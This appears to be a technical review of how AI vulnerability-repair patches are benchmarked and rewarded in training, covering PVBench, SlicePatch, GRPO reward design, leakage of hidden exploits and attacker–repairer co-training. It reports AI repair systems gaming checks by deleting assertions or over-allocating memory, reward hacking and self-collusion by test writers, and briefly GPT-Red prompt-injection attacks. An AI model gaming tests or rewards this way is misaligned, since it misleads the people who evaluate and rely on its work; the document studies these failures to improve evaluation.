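`IS_STRING` is 6, so the sum has to be below 12. For `range(9.9, '0')` it is exactly 12. PHP therefore tries to read 9.9 as text and crashes. The developers replaced the sum with a check on each argument:

```c
if (start_type < IS_STRING || end_type < IS_STRING)
```

The first argument's type number is 5, so PHP now handles the pair as numbers and returns ten values, from 9.9 down to 0.9.

A repair system gave Yu and colleagues a patch that left the faulty sum in place and added a check just before PHP reads the arguments as text. The check throws an error if either argument isn't a string, so `range(9.9, '0')` now stops with a message that the first argument must be a valid string.

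Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing suite of about 18,700 tests. But the second patch rejects this call, which is wrong because PHP's documentation allows mixed arguments. The developer's test catches the mistake by comparing the call's result with the ten expected values. An exploit test that runs the same call can miss the mistake because it checks only for a crash.

Comparing the patched program with the old one wouldn't have helped either, since the old one crashed on this call. Someone had to know what PHP was supposed to return.

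### How many patches fail the developer's test?

Yu and colleagues built a benchmark, PVBench, to measure how often this happens. It has 209 vulnerabilities from 20 C and C++ projects, each with an exploit, the existing tests and a developer's test. They left out fixes that added a feature, because the developer's test might then check for something the original program never did.

The developers' tests vary by project. PHP's tests compare printed output. The tests for HDF5, a library for scientific data, call its functions in sequence and check what each one returns. The test for CPython, the standard version of Python, is a script that checks whether a bad call raises the right exception.

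The researchers ran three repair systems with two models from 2025, five times per vulnerability. The "basic tests" in the table are the exploit and the existing tests.

| System and model | Passed the basic tests | Also passed the developer's test | Share of basic passes that failed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 83.5% | 50.1% | 40.1% |
| PatchAgent, GPT-4.1 | 76.4% | 44.5% | 41.7% |
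| San2Patch, Claude Sonnet 4 | 41.3% | 20.7% | 49.8% |
| San2Patch, GPT-4.1 | 37.9% | 19.6% | 48.2% |
| SWE-Agent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.0% | 19.6% | 32.3% |
| SWE-Agent, GPT-4.1 | 14.4% | 8.3% | 41.3% |

Of the 2,952 patches that passed the basic tests, 1,250 (42.3%) failed the developer's test. For 28% of the vulnerabilities, all of these patches failed the developer's test, while for 31% all of them passed. A benchmark's failure rate therefore depends heavily on which vulnerabilities it includes.

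The researchers compared the 1,250 failures with the official fixes and judged that 54% violated the program's specification, as the `range()` patch did. Another 41% changed a different function from the one the developers had fixed, and the remaining 4% were poorly written. On PatchBench, by contrast, the most common problem was checks that were too narrow. This is probably in part because its exploit variants expose narrow checks, while a developer's test is better at exposing changes in behaviour.

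The researchers also read the 1,702 patches that passed the developer's test. They judged 74% equivalent to the official fix, meaning these patches changed the same function, had the same effect and were as efficient. Another 12% worked but were harder to understand or maintain, and 3% were slower.

The other 10%, or 172 patches, got around a check without repairing the fault. Some deleted an assertion, a line that stops the program if a condition that should always be true is false. Others allocated far more memory than the program needed, so that a faulty read no longer ran past the end of it. If these count as failures too, 48% of the patches that passed the basic tests were bad.

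### Newer models

Le and colleagues tested three generations of Claude on their 112 bugs in C, C++, Go and Rust projects. For each bug, the models received a description and instructions for building and testing the project, but not the exploit.

| Model | Stops the exploit | Passes the regression tests | Passes the developer's test | Share of exploit-stopping patches that fail the developer's test |
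|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The regression tests pass nearly every patch and hardly distinguish the models. The developer's tests leave much more room for improvement, since Opus 4.7 failed them on about a third of the bugs whose exploit it had stopped.

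From Sonnet 4.0 to Opus 4.7, the number of patches that passed the developer's test rose by 19, from 49 to 68, while the number that stopped the exploit rose by 14, from 87 to 101. These figures don't support the researchers' description of the improvement on developers' tests as marginal and slower than the improvement on exploits. Most of the increase on developers' tests came with Opus 4.7. Each model made only one run, so differences of a few patches could be chance.

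### Can a good patch fail the developer's test?

A developer's test can reject a patch that fixes the flaw in a different but valid way. Many tests in PVBench are this strict. The one for Exiv2, an image metadata tool, compares the program's messages word for word. A CPython test may accept only a `TypeError`, so a patch that raises a different exception for the same bad call fails.

Yu and colleagues sorted every failed patch into one of three categories of fault, with none for valid alternatives, so their figures don't show how often a valid patch was counted as a failure. The second category is especially doubtful because a patch can change a different function from the official fix and still be correct.

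The harness can also cause a good patch to fail. Le and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Code correctly repaired Fiber, a Go web framework, and then updated one of the project's tests to cover the repair. The developers had changed the same test, and the harness couldn't merge the two versions, so it recorded a failure without running the developers' test. Such conflicts affected up to about 32% of cases in a full run. Le and colleagues have since changed their harness to restore the affected files before it adds the developers' test, and they recommend that other benchmarks report these conflicts separately from failed patches.

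The pass rate can understate the share of good patches, because some valid patches fail, or overstate it, because some patches pass by getting around a check. It is therefore not strictly a bound in either direction, though Le and colleagues treat it as a lower bound and Yu and colleagues treat it as an upper bound.

A test failure is most convincing when the project's documentation specifies the behavior being tested, as it does for `range()`. If a patch fails only because its error message is worded differently, a person should review the patch before the benchmark counts it as bad.

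Even a justified test failure doesn't show that an attacker can still exploit the program. The `range()` patch fails its test but stops the crash. Other failing patches do leave a security problem, such as one for the compiler project LLVM in which the model tried to detect a sum too large to store by checking whether the result was smaller than expected. The C++ standard lets compilers assume that such an overflow never happens, so a compiler may remove the check and bring the flaw back. An evaluator has to run exploits as well as tests to tell these cases apart.

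Passing the developer's test is also limited evidence that a patch is secure. It nearly always means the known exploit no longer works. Le and colleagues' controlled experiments produced 734 results, and in only one did a patch pass the test without stopping the exploit. But developers can test only for attacks they have thought of. If the plexus-utils developers had written a test in 2016, it would probably have left out the sibling directory, as their fix did.

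### Comparing responses before and after the patch

Many web applications have no usable test suite. In *Web Application Vulnerability Repair via Context-Aware Fault Localization and Directed Differential Fuzzing*, Wang and Meng describe SlicePatch, a repair system for PHP applications that works without a test suite. It runs two copies of the application, one with the patch and one without.

1. SlicePatch takes the web address and parameters from the known exploit, along with values that appear in the code the patch changed.
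2. A fuzzer generates variations on them and sends each request to both copies.
3. SlicePatch rejects the patch if an attack still works on the patched copy, if the patch causes a PHP error, or if the two copies respond differently to a harmless request.

Two responses match if they have the same status code and the same content, apart from details that change with every request, such as timestamps. If they differ, SlicePatch repeats the request and counts the difference only if it appears again.

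Wang and Meng tested the system with seven models on 96 vulnerabilities. It rejected 7,002 patches along the way. Of these, 4,502 had failed to stop the original exploit, and the fuzzing stage caught the other 2,500:

| Reason for rejection during fuzzing | Patches |
|---|---|
| A variant of the attack still worked | 592 |
| The patch caused a PHP error | 862 |
| The application responded differently to a harmless request | 1,046 |

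DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o wrote 983 of the 1,046 patches in the last row, while GPT-5 wrote one. Better models may rarely break these pages, or their damage may be harder for a fuzzer to detect.

When SlicePatch rejects a patch, it sends the reason to the model so the model can try again. GPT-5 repaired 91 of the 96 vulnerabilities with this feedback, and 80 when the researchers turned the fuzzing off.

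The comparison also rejected two correct patches, one for the medical records system OpenEMR and one for the database tool phpMyAdmin. Some of the fuzzer's requests had changed permissions or database settings in one copy but not the other, so the two no longer matched. Restoring both databases between requests would prevent this, but the researchers decided it would take too long.

SlicePatch has also made the opposite mistake and accepted a broken patch, similar to one that rejects every input. The patch, for the photo gallery Piwigo, contained a syntax error that broke the login page. The fuzzer spent its whole hour trying to log in, so it found no attacks and no errors. The researchers have since changed the fuzzer to treat repeated login failures as a failed test.

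SlicePatch uses the original program as its standard for correct behaviour, so it can't check a patch's behaviour on inputs that the original handled wrongly, such as `range(9.9, '0')`. PatchBench compares each patch with a correctly repaired version instead. That could expose the `range()` mistake if the test inputs included such a call, but it could also penalise a valid fix that behaves differently from that version.

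### Human review

A person reading the patch can notice a deleted assertion or a disabled feature that no test covers. P2PATCH's reviewers rejected 26 of GPT-5.6-luna's patches for this kind of damage. Reviewers may be more lenient if they know a patch came from the system they hope will win. If they have seen the held-out exploits, they may judge a patch by whether it will pass the final test. P2PATCH's blinded review avoids both problems.

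Reviewers can disagree about what counts as damage. Yu and colleagues each classified the PVBench patches independently, then discussed their differences until they agreed. This is slow, but it makes the result depend less on one person's opinion.

### Reporting security and behaviour separately

The plexus-utils example shows why a benchmark should report exploit coverage and preserved behaviour separately before combining them. Suppose a benchmark has three exploits (`../escape.txt`, `../../escape.txt` and `../target_EVIL/f`) and three harmless entries (`docs/readme.txt`, `docs/../readme.txt` and `notes..txt`).

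| Version of the program | Exploits blocked | Harmless entries extracted | Average of the two | Product of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refuse every archive | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Refuse any name containing `..` | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 2016 prefix check | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 2025 check | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

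Averaging the security and functionality scores gives half marks to a patch that does nothing and to one that refuses every archive. Multiplying the scores is more sensible because it gives both patches zero.

Either way, the combined score ranks the 2016 check above the patch that refuses any name containing `..`. A company whose servers are under attack might still prefer the stricter patch for a few days, while the library's maintainers probably couldn't release it. Separate scores let each decide what matters more. 1Password's study allows this too, because it separately lists the 20.1% of patches that fixed the flaw but changed the application's behaviour.

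Separate scores also make a weak set of tests easier to spot. If all three harmless entries had ordinary names like `docs/readme.txt`, the patch that refuses `..` would get full marks on both measures. A reader who sees that the behaviour score is based on three similar inputs will know not to rely on it.

But two separate averages can't show how many patches pass both tests. Suppose 80 of 100 patches stop every exploit and 80 preserve every tested behaviour. Then 80 patches pass both tests if the same 20 fail both, but only 60 do if no patch fails both. A benchmark therefore also needs to check each patch against both conditions and report how many meet them, as PatchBench does when it counts a task as solved.

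## What changes when these scores are used to train models?

When shallow patches score well, the scores mislead the people who read them. If developers also train a model on those scores, the model learns to write shallow patches.

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the more successful kinds of attempt more likely. The reward is the number the training program uses to measure how successful each attempt was.

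Le and colleagues warn that any bad patch a benchmark accepts can teach a model to write more patches like it. Such patches could be common, since 42% of those that passed the usual test in Yu and colleagues' experiments failed the developer's test.

### Three ways to reward a patch

Suppose a vulnerability has ten exploit variants, all equally likely to appear in a test. A shallow patch blocks six of them and a complete patch blocks all ten.

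1. **One fixed exploit.** A patch earns 1 if it stops the known exploit and 0 otherwise. The shallow patch earns 1 if that exploit is among its six, which it usually will be if the repair agent worked from it.
2. **A hidden set of variants.** The harness draws three variants that the repair agent has not seen. If the reward is the fraction blocked, the shallow patch earns 0.6 on average. If the patch must block all three, it earns 1 with probability 6/10 × 5/9 × 4/8 = 1/6.
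3. **An attacker that responds to the patch.** An attacker agent reads the patch and searches for a bypass, and the patch earns 1 if the search fails. If the attacker finds an existing gap 90% of the time, the shallow patch earns 0.1 on average.

A complete patch always earns 1 if every exploit in the test is valid. The table adds two other incomplete patches, and all of them are assumed to block the fixed exploit.

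| Variants blocked | Fixed exploit | Fraction of hidden variants | All three hidden variants | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 6 of 10 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| 9 of 10 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.1 |
| 10 of 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Scoring with the fixed exploit gives the model no reward for improving any of these patches. The fraction rewards every step, but it gives 0.9 to a patch that an attacker can still get past. Requiring all three increases the reward for the last step and leaves almost none for the early steps. Scoring with the attacker in this example gives no extra reward for partial progress, although a real attacker would probably take longer to find a gap when only one remains than when there are seven.

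Many training methods compare several attempts at the same task. In a common one, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an attempt with reward *R* has the advantage

*A* = (*R* − *μ*) / *σ*

where *μ* is the group's average reward and *σ* its standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Take a group of three shallow patches and one complete one. With the fixed exploit, all four earn 1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the difference. If the reward is the fraction of all ten variants blocked, the complete patch has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58. Rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1 would give exactly the same advantages, because dividing by *σ* removes the size of the gap. It therefore matters more that a reward ranks patches correctly than that it punishes bad ones heavily.

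Each of these rewards also needs a part that scores preserved behaviour, or the model can earn full marks by writing patches that reject all input. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) shows the risk in a related task, writing secure code. Removing the part of the reward that preserved the program's structure made the code slightly safer, but it worked much less well.

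### What published repair systems reward

Several systems that use reinforcement learning for vulnerability repair don't run an exploit. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, explains that reliable results from running the code are often unavailable. Two of the systems it covers, SecRepair and PairCode, reward a patch for resembling a reference patch. This takes little compute, but it penalises correct patches that look different. For plexus-utils, it would have taught a model to reproduce the 2016 check, including the missing slash.

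*Semantics-Aligned, Curriculum-Driven, and Reasoning-Enhanced Vulnerability Repair Framework* (2025) describes SeCuRepair, which tries to give credit for patches that mean the same as the reference but are written differently. It also scores patches without running any code, so it has the same difficulty with an incomplete official fix.

*SynthFix* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models using a combination of compiler checks, a security scan and, where available, public tests. Across five small models, it reports relative gains over simpler training of up to 54% in working code and up to 14% in patches that pass the security checks. A scanner can reward a patch for removing a suspicious pattern even if an attacker can still reach the flaw, so the security gain still needs to be tested with held-out exploits.

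### How hidden exploits leak through scores

P2PATCH keeps its held-out exploits out of the container during repair, which protects them in a single evaluation. But training may score thousands of patches, and each score reveals something about the exploits used to compute it.

Suppose the harness tests every patch against the same three hidden variants out of the ten, and the reward is the fraction blocked. A patch that blocks only one variant scores 1/3 if that variant is in the hidden set and 0 otherwise. Nine such patches, each blocking a different variant, are enough to identify the whole set. The model can then get full reward by blocking those three variants and leaving the other seven open. Training can produce this behavior without any planning by the model, because it reinforces whatever kinds of patches score well.

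A pass-or-fail score leaks information about the held-out set more slowly. Each score carries at most one bit, and there are 120 possible sets of three variants, so identifying the set for certain takes at least seven scores. If the harness draws a new set each time, there is no fixed set to learn, and a patch that blocks only three variants passes once in 120 draws on average.

Selecting by score can leak information about the exploits even without training. If a developer generates 20 shallow patches, each blocking a different random set of six variants, the chance that at least one passes the fixed set of three exploits is 1 − (5/6)²⁰, or about 97%. The developer may then keep that patch and believe it is complete. Choosing between prompts or model versions by their scores on the same exploits has a similar effect.

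Statisticians have the same problem with a holdout set, the data they put aside to check a conclusion. *The reusable holdout* (Dwork et al., 2015) showed that analysts can overfit this data without training on it, if they use each result to decide what to try next. In one simulation, the data contained no real pattern. A model whose variables were chosen with the help of the holdout still seemed to predict well on the holdout, but it did no better than chance on new data.

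Their remedy, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the result on the holdout. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result. If they don't, the analyst sees the holdout result with random noise added. This lets analysts reuse the holdout many more times before its results become unreliable.

The mathematical guarantee assumes independent samples from one population, and a handful of related exploits for one flaw doesn't fit that assumption well. The approach still suggests three precautions for training repair models:

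- Draw fresh variants for each reward, and certify them before use.
- Limit the feedback, for example to pass or fail, without showing which exploit worked.
- Keep a final suite that nobody uses for rewards or for choosing between versions of the model.

The second precaution has a drawback, because feedback that reveals less about the exploits may also give the model less information about how to improve. The final suite should also cover different vulnerabilities from those used in training, preferably in different projects. A new exploit for a flaw that the model has repaired hundreds of times in training is a weak test of how well it repairs unfamiliar flaws.

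### Training the attacker and the repair model together

An attacker that learns during training could keep supplying new exploit variants. As of October 2026, no published run seems to train a repair model against an agent that searches its patches for exploits. P2PATCH, RvB and the contest by Heldt and colleagues all run loops of attack and repair, but they keep the models' weights fixed. The closest training experiments use a different task or give the attacker a different role.

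Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, train one model to write short programs and another to write tests that expose their bugs. The test writer sees the program, much as an attacker agent sees a patch. A store called the Mistake Book keeps tests that earlier programs failed. Let *H* be the share of these old tests that a program passes, *N* the share of new tests that it passes, and *V* the share of new tests that are valid. Once the store has tests for a task, the rewards are:

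program writer: (*H* + *N*) / 2

test writer: *V* / 2 + (*H* − *N* + 1) / 4

If all the new tests are valid and a program passes 90% of the old tests but only 50% of the new ones, the program writer earns 0.70 and the test writer 0.85. If the program instead passes every new test, the program writer earns 0.95 and the test writer about 0.73.

The Mistake Book resembles P2PATCH's growing list of exploits, except that a test is removed once the current programs pass it. An old mistake could therefore return and go unnoticed until the test writer finds it again.

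The table shows average scores on three programming benchmarks for the smallest model, which has 1.5 billion parameters.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 51.21 |
| Fixed tests written by people | 56.23 |
| Joint training, test writer can't see the program | 55.00 |
| Joint training, test writer sees the program | 56.95 |
| Fixed tests from the test writer after joint training | 56.75 |

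Letting the test writer read the program improved results by about two points, a promising sign for attackers that read patches. But joint training beat fixed human tests by only 0.7 points here and by 0.35 with the largest model. Fixed tests from the trained test writer did almost as well as joint training (last row), which suggests that little of the benefit came from the live opponent. A project might get most of the gain by training an attacker once and saving its exploits, although a security flaw may leave more room for a targeted attack than these short programs do.

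*Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work in security. An attacker edits a real application to complete a development task while hiding a weakness in it. The attacker gets no reward unless the program builds and passes its tests, and a real exploit works. A defender reviews the change and reports whether it is dangerous. In one version of the task, the defender also has to identify where an attack enters the code and where it takes effect.

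The defender never repairs anything, and the attacker doesn't have to search for a place where the weakness works because it is given one. On four applications outside its training, the defender averaged 64.8% accuracy over safe and vulnerable changes, compared with 50% for guessing. This was 5.5 points higher than ordinary training on labelled examples achieved. The results support training against an attacker whose success depends on running code, but they don't show that this training produces better patches.

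### When the attacker is too weak or too strong

The defender's reward rises when the defender improves, but also when the attacker stops improving. Pahwa and colleagues therefore measure progress against older attackers and an outside attacker not used in training. A repair model needs the same check, since if its patches start surviving every attack, a new attacker can help show whether the patches are better or the old attacker has stopped improving.

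Joint training can also reward an attacker for being weak. If one model writes both the programs and the tests, easy tests help its own programs pass, and this can outweigh the penalty for poor tests. Wang and colleagues call this self-collusion and use two separate models to prevent it. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that rewarding a test just because all correct programs pass it also teaches the test writer to produce tests that nearly any program passes.

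If the attacker is so strong that every patch in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. When each patch has a 2% chance of success, only about 8% of groups of four contain both a success and a failure. The attacker in Heldt and colleagues' contest won 115 of 117 rounds, so training on those results would have wasted most of the groups.

*SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured this waste in ordinary bug repair. One model planted bugs and another made four attempts to fix each. Of the 63 groups of attempts, 47 contained only failures and three only successes, so 79.4% gave the model nothing to learn from. A stronger model solved 17 of the 47 at least once. The researchers used its reliable successes as worked examples, then returned to reinforcement learning on tasks where the weaker model's results had become mixed.

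Adding the stronger model's examples on carefully selected tasks raised the weaker model's score on SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software problems, from 27.7% to 31.7%. With less careful task selection, the score was 29.9%, so some of the gain came from the examples themselves. A repair model facing a strong attacker could probably use such examples too.

Another approach is to reward the opponent for setting problems of the right difficulty. Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, train one model both to plant bugs and to repair them. The bug planter earns −1 for an invalid bug and −0.8 for a valid bug that the model repairs on every attempt or on none. Otherwise, it earns 1 − 1.8*s*, where *s* is the share of repair attempts that succeed. A bug that the model repairs in one of eight attempts therefore earns 0.775.

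The method improved the model's score by 10.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on SWE-bench Pro, and beat training on human-written problems. But the difficulty reward contributed little, since rewarding the bug planter for any valid bug worked almost as well. This may be because a success rate from a few attempts is a noisy measure of difficulty.

### Bypasses that should not earn a reward

An attacker in training will use whatever earns reward, including crashes from unrelated bugs. If these crashes count against a patch, the repair model receives a penalty for a complete fix and may learn to disable more of the program.

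*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on Xiaomi's language model, describes training an attacker model to reproduce known memory errors. The attacker earns reward only if its crash has the same error type as the original and occurs in the same place in the project's code. The developers rejected a language model as judge because its verdicts on the same exploit varied between runs.

This rule works for reproducing a known crash but is too narrow for finding bypasses. In the mruby case, one compiler mistake made several routines read the wrong memory. An attacker that bypassed a patch at the original crash site by crashing a different routine would get no reward. Checking bypasses against the official fix would also wrongly reject some, such as `../target_EVIL/f` for plexus-utils. People may need to judge some of these cases during a training run, which is hard to do for thousands of rewards.

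An attacker that writes its own test program can also cheat through the test. Wei and colleagues show that a bug planter could in theory write a test that passes at random about 20% of the time, close to the rate that earns it the most. The repair model can't raise its pass rate on such a test. Rerunning the test may not expose the trick, because the result can depend on the exact text of the patched code and stay the same on every run. Running the test on several correct patches with different wording would probably expose it.

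### Repairs that fit one opponent

Even when the attacks are valid, a repair model may learn to stop only the kinds its opponent uses most. Wei and colleagues describe a bug planter that keeps planting one type of bug and hides it more deeply each time. The problems remain difficult, but the repair model learns nothing about other types of bug.

In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) observed a similar effect. They trained one model to plant and fix bugs in short programs. It kept getting better at fixing its own bugs, but its repairs of human-written bugs improved at first and then got worse. To correct this, they added reference bugs to the training and rewarded the model for planting similar ones. The average repair rate was seven points higher than with ordinary self-play, but only 3.4 points higher on bugs that people had written or edited. The reference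 bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, so the gain on unfamiliar kinds of bug could be smaller.

Bypasses of official fixes could serve as the reference set for vulnerability repair. The 14 gaps in VulnRepairBench that developers later closed would be a start, but evaluators couldn't then use the same gaps to calibrate an attacker or test the trained model.

Models can also be trained against several opponents. *GPT-Red* (2026) studies attacks that hide instructions in a model's input. Attackers that trained against a fixed defender did better mainly against that defender and worse against others, while using several defenders made the attacks more varied. Pahwa and colleagues found that a single attacker and defender settled on one strategy and stopped learning, so they keep four of each. Every 50 rounds, they replace the weakest with a modified copy of a stronger one or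 a blend of two. Their ranking gives extra credit for attacking or defending differently from the rest.
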